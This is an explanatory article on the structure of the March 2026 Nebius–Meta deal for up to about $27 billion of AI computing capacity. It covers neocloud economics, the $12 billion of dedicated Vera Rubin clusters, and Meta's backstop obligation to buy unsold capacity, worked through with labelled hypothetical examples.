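# The Contract Structure of the Nebius–Meta Deal of March 2026

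## Nebius, Meta and the business of renting AI computing capacity

On March 13, 2026, Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to buy up to about $27 billion of AI computing capacity from Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam. Meta will spend $12 billion of that on whole clusters of AI chips reserved for its use for five years, with deliveries starting in early 2027. The rest, up to $15 billion, is a backstop. Nebius plans to rent certain other clusters to other customers, and Meta must buy any capacity in those clusters that Nebius does not sell.

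These terms come from Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2026), a short report to the US securities regulator that included a press release but not the contract. The way a company like Nebius spends and earns its money explains why the deal includes a promise to buy its leftover capacity, even though it was selling all the capacity it could bring online at the time.

### From Yandex to Nebius

Nebius is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips and the data centres around them. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, which announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius five days before the Meta deal became public. Hyperscalers, the older and far larger cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, sell computing for every purpose. A neocloud designs its data centres for AI work from the start, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to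 Nebius* (2026).

The company that owns this young business was called Yandex N.V. until 2024. It was the Dutch parent of the Russian search and internet group that Arkady Volozh, now chief executive of Nebius, co-founded in the 1990s. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Nasdaq suspended trading in the company's shares. The European Union put Volozh under sanctions, then lifted them in early 2024 after he publicly condemned the invasion. In July 2024 the company finished selling all its businesses in Russia, at a valuation of about $5.4 billion in cash and its own shares, according to Yandex N.V.'s *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024). It kept its cloud and AI technology and a self-driving car unit, as The Moscow Times (2024) reported, and took the name Nebius Group. Trading on Nasdaq resumed in October 2024.

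Nebius started out with a lot of cash and very little business, holding $2.4 billion at the end of 2024 against revenue of $91.5 million for that year. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026) gives revenue of $981 million for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nearly all of that revenue comes from AI computing. The group also owns Avride, which develops self-driving vehicles, and TripleTen, an online school, and it has a stake in the database company ClickHouse.

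Nebius sells computing in two ways. It rents entire large clusters to single big customers for several years at a time. It also runs a shared cloud, on which many smaller customers (AI start-ups at first and, increasingly, ordinary companies) rent parts of the same infrastructure together with Nebius's own software. The managers call the shared cloud the core business and say openly that they value the big contracts largely as a way to pay for it.

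### Why the money goes out first

On Nebius' November 2025 results call, Volozh broke down the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) for a data centre (*NBIS Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Land and a power connection account for about 1%, the building with its electrical and cooling equipment for another 18% to 20%, and the GPUs for the remaining 80% or so.

Once a finished building has power, Nebius still has to commission it, build the network, assemble the clusters, install its software and bring the customers on before the site earns anything. Andrey Korolenko, one of the company's managers, said this takes "a few months" when Nebius (2026) presented its second-quarter results, and he expected sites that get power by the end of 2026 to become active over the first half of 2027. The construction that comes first can also run late, and Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap,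 hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported such delays in November.

Meanwhile, the chips are aging as Nvidia's Blackwell generation already gives way to the next one, Vera Rubin, on which Meta's reserved clusters will run. Until the end of 2025, Nebius spread the cost of its equipment over four years in its accounts. From 2026 it uses five, so a machine bought for $100 counts as a cost of $20 a year instead of $25, though the cash spent is the same. Even spread over several years, these costs are a heavy burden for a company growing this fast. Depreciation and amortization, the yearly charge for assets wearing out, came to $404 million in 2025, or 76% of revenue.

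How fast chips lose their *market* value is less clear. On the February 2026 earnings call, Nebius's managers said that prices had held up even for older generations (Moomoo's transcript, *Nebius Q4 2025 earnings conference call*). They said customers were renewing rentals of Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, for 12 months or longer at slightly higher prices. This is the seller's own account, given during a shortage. It shows that old chips need not become worthless when new ones arrive, but it doesn't show what a Blackwell cluster will fetch in 2030.

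That uncertainty is demand risk, the risk that a provider builds capacity and then finds too few buyers or has to sell at too low a price. A cluster can be fully rented and still lose money if the price is too low.

In November 2025 Volozh's plan was for Nebius to secure as much land and power as it could, because that was cheap, and to put up as many buildings as its capital allowed. To limit risk, it would buy GPUs, the big expense, only in line with "contracted or clearly visible demand". By the second-quarter call of 2026, after the Meta deal, the emphasis had shifted. Volozh said that Nebius builds capacity ahead of contracts, and Marc Boroditsky, who spoke for the sales side, said that it had deliberately started selling capacity less far in advance. Because prices were rising, Nebius could charge more by selling later, but waiting also exposed it to more risk that demand would weaken.

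### What different customers promise

A contract can take much of this risk off the builder, usually through a take-or-pay clause, which requires the customer to pay for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Boroditsky described Nebius's business as a whole as take-or-pay. The company's regulatory filings on its Microsoft contract and on the March 2026 Meta deal do not use the phrase, but both describe capacity reserved for the customer over a fixed term.

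A take-or-pay contract protects the supplier only if the customer can pay, however, so lenders care whether a customer is investment-grade, meaning that credit agencies rate its risk of default as low. Microsoft and Meta are investment-grade, but most AI start-ups have no such rating, and a five-year promise from a start-up is worth little if the company closes in the second year. Volozh said in February 2026 that some start-ups had disappeared during 2025, while others had grown from ordering hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands.

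On the second-quarter call Volozh sorted Nebius's contracts by length and gave prices per megawatt, the industry's usual measure of size, which counts the electric power a cluster draws:

| Type of contract | Length | Price per megawatt | Main attraction for Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, with investment-grade customers | About 5 years in the Microsoft and Meta contracts | Not disclosed | Makes the buildout easier to finance |
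| Mid-term, in the core AI cloud | 1 to 3 years | $20–25 million | Upfront payments covering 50–60% of the associated capital expenditure |
| Short-term, for urgent needs | Up to 6 months | $40–50 million, sometimes more | A large premium |

Volozh did not say what period the prices cover, but they are probably annual. An analyst on the same call asked about annual contract value per megawatt, and the finance chief, Dado Alonso, said that deals at more than $20 million per megawatt pay back in less than two years. Nebius was still negotiating most of the short-term prices and had signed one short-term deal.

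The price missing from the first row is important, and it can be roughly estimated for the Microsoft contract. The contract is worth about $17.4 billion over five years, and *Nebius' Monster Microsoft Deal Fuels Further Expansion* (Matsumoto, 2025) gives the size of the site as 300 megawatts. That makes $58 million per megawatt over the whole term, or about $11.6 million a year, roughly half the mid-term price. If Microsoft takes less than the full site, the true figure is higher. Part of the gap also reflects a rising market rather than the length of the contract, since Microsoft signed in September 2025 and by mid-2026 an auction of Blackwell capacity had fetched 15% more than Nebius had ever charged before.

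Still, the estimate gives a rough idea of how much revenue Nebius gives up for the certainty of a long contract. A two-year contract at $20–25 million a year brings in $40–50 million per megawatt, after which Nebius still owns the chips and can rent them out again. To match the $58 million from Microsoft, the next three years would have to bring in only $8–18 million in total, which is between a tenth and a third of the earlier yearly price. If chips keep close to their recent value, Nebius earns more from shorter contracts. If the market collapses in the third year, the long contract earns more and also lets Nebius keep paying its lenders.

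Certainty of payment tracks contract length less closely than the table suggests. A mid-term customer that has paid for half the hardware in advance has taken on much of the risk, whatever its credit rating. About 70% of the deals that Nebius closed in the second quarter of 2026 included a prepayment. Some customers of the "shared" cloud are also now large. Four of that quarter's deals averaged more than $1 billion, and the short-term customers want whole clusters to themselves for a few months. The long contracts stand out because they combine a five-year term with a very safe payer.

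### Nebius before the March 2026 deal

Nebius signed the first of its very large contracts with Microsoft on September 8, 2025. According to Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025), Microsoft gets GPU capacity at a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, in several tranches, or batches, during 2025 and 2026. The contract is worth $17.4 billion, which can rise to about $19.4 billion if Microsoft takes additional services or capacity. Microsoft may cancel a tranche if Nebius delivers it late, beyond a grace period, and has no substitute to offer. Both sides' obligations would begin only once Nebius confirmed that it had the extra financing it needed to build. Nebius planned to raise some of that money by borrowing against the contract, and expected Microsoft's credit quality to improve the terms (Nebius, 2025). The day after the announcement, it set out to raise $3 billion.

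The first contract with Meta followed in November 2025, worth about $3 billion over five years. Volozh said that its size "was limited only by the capacity that we had available", and that Nebius could probably have signed a bigger one otherwise. As chief executive, he had an incentive to say this, but other evidence is consistent with his account. Nebius sold all its available capacity in the last two quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and the average contract length for new cloud customers grew by 50%.

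In early 2026, Nebius had enough customers but was short of finished data centres, and it had only part of the money to build them. It reported revenue of $529.8 million and an operating loss of $596.2 million for 2025, when it spent $4.07 billion on property and equipment, nearly eight times its revenue. For 2026, it planned capital expenditure of $16 billion to $20 billion and expected revenue of $3 billion to $3.4 billion.

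The managers said in February that they already had about 60% of this money from cash, operations and customers' commitments, which left some $6.4 billion to $8 billion to find. Upfront payments from the long contracts made up most of the $834 million in cash that operations brought in during the last quarter of 2025. Ophir Nave, the chief operating officer, added that Nebius had no corporate-level debt, which is true only if one leaves out convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Nebius had raised almost $4.2 billion from such notes during 2025 and ended the year with $4.1 billion of long-term debt on its balance sheet. It had not yet borrowed against any of its customer contracts.

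### Why Meta rents as well as builds

Meta is one of the biggest builders of data centres. SiliconANGLE (2026) put its planned spending for the year at $115 billion to $135 billion. The Nebius deal is worth at most $27 billion, which would come to $5.4 billion a year if spread evenly over five years, so it is a modest addition to what Meta builds for itself.

The most obvious reason to rent computing capacity is to get it sooner. Volozh argues that the largest technology companies cannot build everything the market needs. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Nebius sells to them, but Kataria (2026), in *Nebius surges on AI demand as revenues set to multiply*, also describes an industry-wide shortage of AI data centres. Nebius had all the capacity in Meta's first contract running by early February 2026, less than three months after announcing the deal, because the sites were already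 well advanced. Meta's second contract was for far more capacity than Nebius had ready, and delivery would not begin for most of a year.

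## The master agreement and the $12 billion of dedicated capacity

Nebius and Meta signed an Infrastructure Service Agreement on March 13, 2026. In its Form 6-K, Nebius names the parties as Nebius, Inc., a wholly owned subsidiary of the listed Nebius Group N.V., and Meta Platforms, Inc., the listed parent of the Meta group. Nebius therefore has a claim on Meta itself, which has investment-grade credit, rather than on a smaller company that Meta set up for the deal. Meta has claims only against the Nebius subsidiary, unless the subsidiary's parent has given a guarantee.

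### One framework, several orders

Under the master agreement, the two companies "will enter into a series of orders", each lasting five years. A master agreement sets the general rules for every purchase, such as what happens when a delivery is late or how much one side can claim from the other. Each order then specifies the equipment, site, start date and fee. When another site is ready, the companies can add an order without renegotiating the general rules.

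Splitting the purchase into orders also means that if Nebius fails badly at one site, Meta may have grounds to end that order while the others continue. Some master agreements have a cross-default clause, which treats a serious breach of one order as a breach of all of them. Whether this agreement has one is not public.

The orders for dedicated capacity (clusters reserved for Meta) total $12 billion, and the backstop can add up to $15 billion. Nebius (2026) put the combined contract value at "up to approximately $27 billion" in its press release. Some coverage dropped the "up to", including the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Nebius secures $27B AI infrastructure commitment from Meta Platforms* (2026), though the article itself gives the split. Meta could pay as little as $12 billion under the agreement if other customers take all the capacity that the backstop covers.

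The $27 billion does not include Meta's November 2025 contract with Nebius. Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised Nebius on both deals, lists that contract separately at about $3 billion over five years. The $12 billion of dedicated orders in the new deal is four times that amount.

### What Meta gets for the $12 billion

The dedicated orders cover clusters at several locations, along with the storage and connectivity they need. Storage has to feed training data to thousands of GPUs at once and hold regular snapshots of the model so that engineers can restart training after a machine fails. Connectivity lets Meta move data and finished models between Nebius's sites and its own. Meta buys all of this as a service from Nebius, which pays for the hardware and runs it.

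Nebius will deliver the capacity in tranches, starting in early 2027. If Meta paid in equal instalments, $12 billion over five years would come to $2.4 billion a year once all the tranches were running. That is 70% to 80% of the $3 billion to $3.4 billion in revenue that Nebius expects for 2026, but less than the Microsoft contract's average of about $3.5 billion a year.

The first year will bring in less, because most of the capacity will run for only part of it. Suppose four equal tranches, each worth $3 billion over five years, or $50 million a month, start on the first day of February, May, August and November 2027. They would run for 11, 8, 5 and 2 months that year, for a total of 26 months of fees, or $1.3 billion. The table compares this schedule with one in which Nebius delivers every tranche three months late. Both schedules are invented, because the real number, size and dates of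 the tranches are not public.

| Calendar year | Revenue if on time | Revenue if every tranche is three months late |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.30 billion | $0.75 billion |
| 2028 | $2.40 billion | $2.35 billion |
| 2029 to 2031, each year | $2.40 billion | $2.40 billion |
| 2032 | $1.10 billion | $1.65 billion |
| 2033 | none | $0.05 billion |
| Total | $12 billion | $12 billion |

A three-month delay cuts the first year's revenue by more than two-fifths. The total in the table stays the same, on the assumption that each tranche runs for a full five years from its own delivery. If the end dates were fixed instead, Nebius would permanently lose three months of fees on all the capacity, or $600 million.

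Assuming equal tranches may also overstate 2027 revenue. If the four made up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the capacity in that order, revenue that year would be $1 billion even with every delivery on time. The dedicated capacity brings in no revenue in 2026, which is consistent with Nebius leaving its guidance for that year unchanged when it announced the deal. Spending starts before the revenue does. Nebius' *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records finance chief Dado Alonso saying in August 2026 that the company was already building capacity for 2027 demand.

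The five-year term matches the period over which Nebius now depreciates its equipment. If Nebius keeps that schedule, it will have written off nearly the whole cost of the machines it uses for Meta by the time the orders end. It will still own them, and any revenue they bring in after that will be in addition to the $12 billion.

### Late delivery, poor service and the right to leave

According to the filing, the terms include service-level commitments, discounted monthly fees for late delivery, termination rights, indemnities and limits on liability. These are standard headings in a contract for computing services. How much protection each provides depends on numbers and definitions that Nebius has not published, so the figures below are illustrations.

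A service-level commitment is a promise about how well a service will work, usually the share of time it will be available. If Nebius promised 99%, a cluster could be down for 7.2 hours in a 30-day month before Nebius broke the promise. The usual remedy is a credit against the next bill. The definition of "available" matters a lot for AI clusters because a large training job spreads one calculation over thousands of GPUs, and a few failed machines can stop all of it. If the contract counts each GPU separately, a cluster with 1% of its GPUs broken is 99% available, even if Meta's job has stopped.

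Under the late-delivery term, Meta pays a reduced monthly fee for any tranche that arrives after its agreed date. If one of the $50 million-a-month tranches from the example arrived three months late, and Meta then got 10% off for six months, Nebius would lose $30 million. Its income from the tranche would also start three months late, delaying $150 million in fees, while it kept paying for any chips it had already bought.

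The monthly fee also suggests that Meta rents the capacity by the month instead of paying for the amount of computing it uses. That would fit a take-or-pay contract, but Meta may still have a way to reduce its payments.

Microsoft's contract is harsher on delay, since Microsoft may cancel a tranche that comes too late. Meta also has some termination rights, but the events that trigger them are not public. The discount may be Meta's only remedy for a late tranche, or it may apply only until the delay is long enough for Meta to cancel.

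The difference is large for Nebius and its lenders. On a $3 billion tranche, a 10% discount for the full five years would cost Nebius $300 million, while cancellation would remove all $3 billion. Nebius would still have the hardware, which it could probably have rented to someone else at a good price in the mid-2026 market. But it would have to find new customers at whatever the market price was when the tranche was canceled.

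Indemnities and liability limits determine who bears large but unlikely losses. An indemnity is a promise by one side to cover certain losses of the other, typically from an outsider's claim, such as a claim that Nebius's software infringes a patent. A liability limit caps what one side can recover from the other. Without a cap, one severe failure could threaten Nebius's survival. Contracts often set the cap at about a year's fees, which here would be $2.4 billion once all the capacity is running, and exclude lost profits. Under such a clause, Meta could not recover what it might have earned from an AI model delayed by a cluster failure.

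### What is not public

Nebius has not published the prices in the orders, the number of megawatts, the sites, the delivery dates of the tranches, the size of the late-delivery discount, the events that allow termination, or whether Meta pays anything in advance.

The dedicated capacity is plausibly between 100 and 200 megawatts, though this is a rough estimate based on Nebius's prices for other customers. At the roughly $11.6 million per megawatt per year that Microsoft appears to pay, Meta's $2.4 billion a year would buy about 207 megawatts. At the $20 million to $25 million that Nebius quoted in August 2026 for contracts of one to three years, it would buy 96 to 120 megawatts. Meta probably pays less than customers on those contracts because it is a safe payer and its contract is longer. It probably pays more than Microsoft because prices had risen since September 2025 and it is getting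 newer chips. Nebius plans to add more than 1,000 megawatts in 2027, so the dedicated orders would take up a tenth to a fifth of that.

Outsiders cannot easily follow Nebius's progress on Meta's clusters because Nebius has not named the sites. The only public description is "multiple locations". Microsoft's capacity, by contrast, is known to be in Vineland, New Jersey, so when a public hearing there ended without a vote on a changed site plan, an analyst could ask about it on the August call. The managers said the project was on track. Using several sites for Meta makes it less likely that one local dispute or late power connection will delay all the capacity, but how much this helps depends on whether Nebius is allowed to move a tranche from one site to another. Andrey Korolenko, one of Nebius's managers, said on the same call that cloud contracts allow this within a region, but he didn't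 say whether contracts for dedicated clusters do.

A prepayment would mainly affect Nebius's cash. Nebius could not count money that Meta paid before delivery as revenue until it provided the service, but it could spend the money on chips straight away and borrow less. Nebius's long contracts had already brought in upfront payments by the end of 2025, which gives some reason to suspect that Meta prepays. In August 2026 Alonso expected more than $9 billion of customer prepayments for the year, but she did not break the sum down by customer, so it doesn't show whether Meta is among them.

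### Vera Rubin and its timetable

The dedicated clusters will run on Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which combines two kinds of chip. Rubin, the GPU, does most of the AI calculation, and Vera, the central processor, prepares the data and directs the work. The main product, the NVL72, is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors. The largest AI models don't fit into the memory of one GPU, so many GPUs have to share a model and constantly exchange results while it runs. Very fast links inside the rack let the 72 GPUs work almost like a single large one. A cluster consists of many such racks, joined by a slower network.

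Nvidia was not yet shipping these systems in volume when Meta signed. Shipments were only beginning in August 2026, when Nvidia forecast $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales for the quarter, about a fifth of its data center revenue (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). On November 17, Nvidia announced that the NVL72 "has shipped" and reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ended October 25. Vera Rubin contributed $20 billion of that, as forecast (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

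So the chips exist in quantity, and a general delay at Nvidia that could have upset the whole schedule is now much less likely. Nebius still needs its own share of the supply. Nvidia has a reason to want Nebius to succeed because it invested $2 billion in the company, but the number of systems it has promised Nebius and their delivery dates are not known.

Nebius also needs finished buildings to put the systems in. Korolenko said in August that Nebius had kept Vera Rubin systems in its labs "for quite a while" and was getting the results it expected. It planned to start deploying them in late 2026 or early 2027 and to continue throughout 2027. He expected the move from Grace Blackwell, the current generation, to be somewhat easier technically than the previous generation change.

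That timetable is compatible with the first deliveries to Meta in early 2027, but it leaves little room for delay. Korolenko added that a new generation of GPUs can affect how long a site with power takes to start earning revenue. If installing Meta's racks takes three months, Nebius can hand them over in March if it starts in December, but a February start would push the handover to May, arguably too late to count as early 2027. His remarks covered Nebius's Vera Rubin systems in general, so Meta's may well come first, but he made them before Tech.eu's November report of delays at Nebius's data centers.

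### Why Meta wants the chips early

Meta is spending heavily to compete with the industry's most capable AI models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026). Newer chips do more calculation per unit of electricity, so at a site with a fixed power supply, Meta can use them to train a larger model or to train the same model sooner.

The choice of chip generation matters more because Meta's orders run for five years, into 2032, and Nvidia will probably have released several newer generations by then. Vera Rubin will be the current generation when the orders start in 2027, whereas Blackwell would already be a generation old, so the hardware should stay competitive for longer.

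Nebius called the project "one of the first large-scale deployments" of Vera Rubin, but other buyers will have had large numbers of these systems for months before Meta's first tranche at Nebius is ready. Nvidia sold $20 billion worth in the first quarter of shipments alone. The systems that Nebius buys for Meta must cost well under $12 billion, because that sum also has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and Nebius's profit. Meta may also install some Vera Rubin systems in its own data centers.

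Meta's advantage is over customers without reserved capacity. Several of the companies that signed contracts worth around $1 billion each with Nebius in the second quarter of 2026 were already in talks about more capacity, including Vera Rubin systems. Meta had reserved its share of Nebius's supply months earlier, at a price agreed before prices rose in mid-2026.

In the press release, Nebius wrote that Meta made its commitment to buy up to $15 billion of additional capacity "in connection with access to these NVIDIA Vera Rubin deployments". Read literally, this means that Meta made the commitment at least partly in exchange for the reserved clusters, in which case the $12 billion understates what Meta gave to get them. The phrase could also be loose drafting.

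## How Meta's obligation to buy unsold capacity works

Meta's commitment to buy up to $15 billion of further capacity is an order under the master agreement, as is its purchase of the dedicated clusters. Meta knows from the start roughly what it will pay for the dedicated clusters, but what it pays for the further capacity depends on how much of it Nebius sells to other customers, and for how long.

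### The clause step by step

Meta's obligation to buy unsold capacity covers only what Nebius called "certain upcoming Nebius clusters" in its press release. Meta does not have to buy capacity that goes unsold in Nebius's other clusters.

Nebius builds these clusters and offers them to customers of its AI cloud, and it can start selling them before the machines are running. In May 2026 its chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said that Nebius would start selling its 2027 capacity in the second half of 2026, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Nebius Group Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

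According to the company's filing (Nebius, 2026), Meta must buy any capacity that Nebius does not sell. This obligation lasts "for the remainder of the period" that ends five years after Nebius first deployed that capacity.

The five years run from when the capacity is deployed, not from when the contract was signed. News reports blurred this distinction. Bloomberg, for example, wrote that Meta would pay as much as $27 billion "over the next five years", which would end in March 2031. Under the filing, a cluster that goes live in April 2027 obligates Meta until the end of March 2032. Nebius expects power at its new Pennsylvania site by the end of 2027. If one of the backstop clusters were there and went live in early 2028, Meta's obligation for it would last until early 2033, almost seven years after the companies signed.

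Meta's obligation covers the "remainder" of the five-year term. If Meta has to start buying unsold capacity partway through, it pays only for the time left and does not begin a new five-year term.

### An invented example

Suppose Nebius switches on a block of capacity on April 1, 2027, and the order sets Meta's price at $10 million a month. The five years end on March 31, 2032. If Nebius never finds another customer, Meta pays $600 million for all 60 months. If another customer rents the block for the first 18 months, leaves at the end of September 2028, and the clause then applies, Meta pays $420 million for the remaining 42 months.

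| What other customers do | What Meta buys | What Meta owes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else rents the block | All of it for 60 months | $600 million |
| One customer rents it for 18 months, then leaves | All of it for 42 months | $420 million |
| One customer rents it for 36 months, then leaves | All of it for 24 months | $240 million |
| One customer rents half of it for the full five years | Half of it for 60 months | $300 million |
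| Customers rent all of it for the full five years | Nothing | Nothing |

Meta's price doesn't limit what Nebius can charge anyone else. If the customer who leaves after 18 months had been paying $14 million a month, Nebius would collect $252 million from that customer and then $420 million from Meta. The total of $672 million is more than Meta would have paid for the whole five years.

Boroditsky said in May that Nebius "should generate more than the $27 billion in revenue" from the agreement if the market stays strong. The extra revenue would come from other customers paying more than $15 billion for the backstop capacity.

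### Meta must buy, and Nebius chooses

Reuters' *Nebius Signs AI Infrastructure Deals with Meta Worth up to $27 Billion* reported on the day of the announcement that Meta would buy the capacity in the backstop clusters "if it is not sold to other customers". Nebius can sell every machine in those clusters to other customers, in which case Meta gets none. The published terms give Meta no right to buy more capacity if it needs it, so the Miami Herald's description of the backstop in May 2026 as "an additional $15 billion option" is easy to misread.

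MBI Deep Dives' *The Honeymoon Phase of Capacity* likens Meta's obligation to buy unsold capacity to a put option, as if Meta had granted Nebius the right to sell at an agreed price.

It is less clear how freely Nebius can use this right. Under the filing's wording, Meta's duty depends only on whether Nebius has sold the capacity to someone else, regardless of whether Nebius found no buyers, disliked their offers, or did not try very hard to sell.

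In the press release, Nebius wrote that it "currently intends to sell this capacity to third-party customers" of its AI cloud, and that Meta will purchase what remains. This wording doesn't oblige Nebius to sell to those customers, and "currently" leaves it room to change its plans. In the disclaimer at the foot of the release, Nebius also warns investors not to treat forward-looking statements like this one as guarantees.

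Boroditsky described Nebius's discretion in the broadest terms. On the May call, an investor asked whether Nebius would sell the capacity to someone else if the economics were better. He replied that this was capacity "that we, at our discretion, can either allocate to Meta or sell" to cloud customers as it comes online, and that Meta had committed to buy it "at our option during the entire five-year contract". On this account, Nebius does not have to look for other buyers first and could allocate all of the capacity to Meta on the first day.

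His account fits the wording of the filing, and as head of sales he presumably knows the contract. But he was speaking to investors and had good reason to stress how much freedom Nebius has. The filing is also only a summary, so the full order could require Nebius to make reasonable efforts to sell the capacity, or to accept any offer above a certain price, without making the filing or the press release inaccurate.

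Suppose the customer in the example leaves and another offers $7 million a month for the remaining 42 months. If Nebius has full discretion, it can decline the offer and charge Meta $10 million a month, earning $126 million more over that period. The backstop then protects Nebius against falling prices as well as idle machines. If the order requires Nebius to accept reasonable offers, it may have to take the $7 million, and the backstop might protect it only when there are no acceptable buyers.

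If Nebius had full discretion, outsiders could also infer less about demand from a purchase by Meta. Nebius might hand over a cluster because demand had collapsed, but it might just as well do so to fill a site quickly or because Meta's price was slightly better than the market price that month.

### Why the $15 billion can only shrink

In the filing, Nebius said the backstop order had "a potential total contract value of up to $15 billion". This most naturally means that Meta would pay $15 billion if Nebius sold none of the covered capacity to anyone else for the full five years. If so, each month that another customer rents some of that capacity permanently lowers the maximum Meta could still owe.

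The $15 billion, spread evenly over 60 months, comes to $250 million a month, the same as 25 blocks like the one in the example. If all 25 went live on the same day and other customers rented all of them for the first two years, the maximum Meta could owe would permanently fall by $6 billion. If demand then collapsed at the start of the third year, Nebius could claim at most $9 billion from Meta. After four fully rented years, it could claim at most $3 billion.

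Customers of Nebius's core AI cloud typically sign for one to three years. When a three-year contract ends, only two years of Meta's obligation are left. The obligation is therefore largest when the clusters are new and smaller by the time the first customers decide whether to renew.

The ceiling could also mean that the covered clusters are worth more than $15 billion in total, with Meta's payments capped at that amount. Boroditsky's phrase "up to $15 billion of any capacity in these clusters" would fit this reading. With 30 blocks instead of 25, the capacity would be worth $18 billion at Meta's price, and Nebius could rent five blocks to other customers for the full five years without reducing the ceiling. Further sales would reduce it as before. This arrangement would be better for Nebius, but nothing published shows that the clusters hold more than $15 billion of capacity.

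Nebius seems to count at least part of the $15 billion as business already won, although the figure is not a forecast of what Meta will pay. On Nebius's August 2026 call, finance chief Dado Alonso spoke of more than $40 billion of customer commitments from deals with investment-grade companies, and Volozh called the $40 billion "contracted backlog". The Microsoft contract, Meta's first contract and Meta's dedicated capacity total only $32.4 billion to $34.4 billion. The $40 billion most likely includes some or all of the backstop, though Nebius could also have signed investment-grade customers that it hasn't named.

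Including the full $15 billion backstop in Nebius's backlog is defensible, since Meta has committed to buy the capacity if nobody else does. But it makes double counting easy. If Nebius rents a backstop cluster to an AI company for $1 billion, that contract replaces part of Meta's commitment, so adding the $1 billion to the backlog would count the same machines twice.

### The price and the clusters

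Nebius has not published the price Meta would pay. In the May question, the investor guessed that Meta was backing the capacity at "a set attractive margin". Boroditsky answered the rest of the question but didn't confirm a margin or give a price.

Meta's price is probably fixed in advance, or at least follows a fixed formula. Nebius could hardly value the order at $15 billion without a price for the capacity. Boroditsky also contrasted Meta's commitment with the "potentially higher market prices" that cloud customers might pay, which makes most sense if Meta's price does not move with the market.

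If Meta instead paid the market price at the time, the backstop would be worth much less to Nebius. If the market price of the block in the example had fallen to $4 million a month when the first customer left, Meta would owe $168 million for the remaining 42 months, compared with $420 million at a fixed $10 million a month. Nebius would have a buyer for the capacity but would still bear the whole fall in price.

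It is also unknown which clusters the backstop covers. Nebius linked the backstop to Meta's access to Vera Rubin systems, but some of the clusters could use Blackwell chips instead. Blackwell capacity would probably be harder to rent out by 2030 and so more likely to end up with Meta.

If the $15 billion is the price of five full years, it comes to $3 billion a year. At the per-megawatt prices used to estimate the dedicated capacity at roughly 100 to 200 megawatts, the backstop would cover about 120 to 260 megawatts. That would be between an eighth and a quarter of the 1,000 megawatts or more that Nebius plans to add in 2027, if all the covered clusters go live that year.

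Andrey Korolenko, who runs infrastructure at Nebius, said in May that larger projects in Alabama and probably Missouri would start to contribute in the first quarter of 2027. These sites are plausible locations for the capacity covered by the backstop, but only because of their timing, and Nebius has not linked either one to it.

### What counts as unsold

Capacity that Nebius has never rented to anyone is plainly unsold. It is less clear whether capacity counts as unsold when a customer rents it for 18 months and then leaves, as in the example. Meta could argue that its obligation to buy that capacity ended when Nebius first sold it.

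The filing's wording supports, though not decisively, the reading that is worse for Meta, in which it must buy capacity that becomes unsold again later in the contract. The word "remainder" shows that Meta's obligation can begin after a cluster goes live. If each cluster were checked for unsold capacity only on the day it went live, Meta would always buy for the full five years and the word would be unnecessary. But "remainder" would also fit a narrower clause that gives Nebius a few months after deployment to find customers and then requires Meta to buy whatever is left. Boroditsky's statement that Nebius can use its option during the *entire* five-year contract supports the broader reading.

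Under the narrow reading, Meta owes nothing for the block after the first customer leaves, compared with $420 million under the broad reading. Nebius would be protected only against failing to find its first customers, which looked unlikely given demand in mid-2026. A neocloud faces more danger when early contracts end and newer chips are on the market, and only the broad reading helps with that.

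Some of Nebius's capacity is hard to class as either sold or unsold. Nebius keeps a portion for self-service customers, who may want machines only for a short time. A GPU that such a customer uses on Monday and leaves idle on Tuesday may not count as unsold. Nebius also runs Token Factory, where customers pay for the output of AI models instead of renting the chips. If Nebius uses part of a backstop cluster for Token Factory and few customers use it, the order would need to specify whether Meta has to take those machines.

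Unsold capacity may also be fragmented. If ten small customers leave at different times, the free machines could be scattered across a cluster that other customers are still using. A large training job needs many machines close together on the same network. In August Boroditsky described a cloud customer who had wanted a "large-scale, contiguous" cluster. A careful buyer in Meta's position would ask for a minimum block size, so that it doesn't have to pay for scattered groups of a few hundred GPUs. Nebius would want Meta to take any machine that is free. The words "any capacity" in Boroditsky's account favor Nebius, but they are too vague to settle the question.

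### Idle months and the way back

Before Meta can make good use of a cluster, it needs time to move data there, connect the site to its own network and plan work for the machines, so the order probably requires Nebius to give notice. Nebius has not said how long any notice period would be or who would pay during it.

If Nebius had to give three months' notice and Meta paid nothing in the meantime, Meta would owe $390 million instead of $420 million after the customer in the example leaves. Nebius would lose the $30 million difference because the end date would not move. If the order allows it, Nebius could avoid that loss by giving notice before the customer leaves, but it would then have to stop looking for a new customer sooner.

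The same problem arises at the start. If Nebius spends the first six months after deployment looking for a better customer and then turns to Meta, the remaining 54 months are worth $540 million. Unless Meta must also pay for those first six months, waiting costs Nebius $60 million. That would give Nebius a reason not to hold out too long for a higher price, even if it is completely free to choose.

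The definition of "deployed" affects this too. If the five years start when Nebius installs the machines, rather than when the cluster is ready for customers, part of the period will pass in testing before Meta could owe anything.

Finally, Nebius might want capacity back after Meta has taken it. Suppose Meta takes over the block in October 2028, and a year later another customer offers $15 million a month. With 30 months left, Nebius would earn $150 million more by switching. But in the filing, Meta buys the unsold capacity "for the remainder of the period", which most naturally means Meta keeps it until the five years end. A broad reading of Boroditsky's language about allocating capacity at Nebius's discretion for the duration of the contract could include taking it back, but he didn't say that Nebius may do so.

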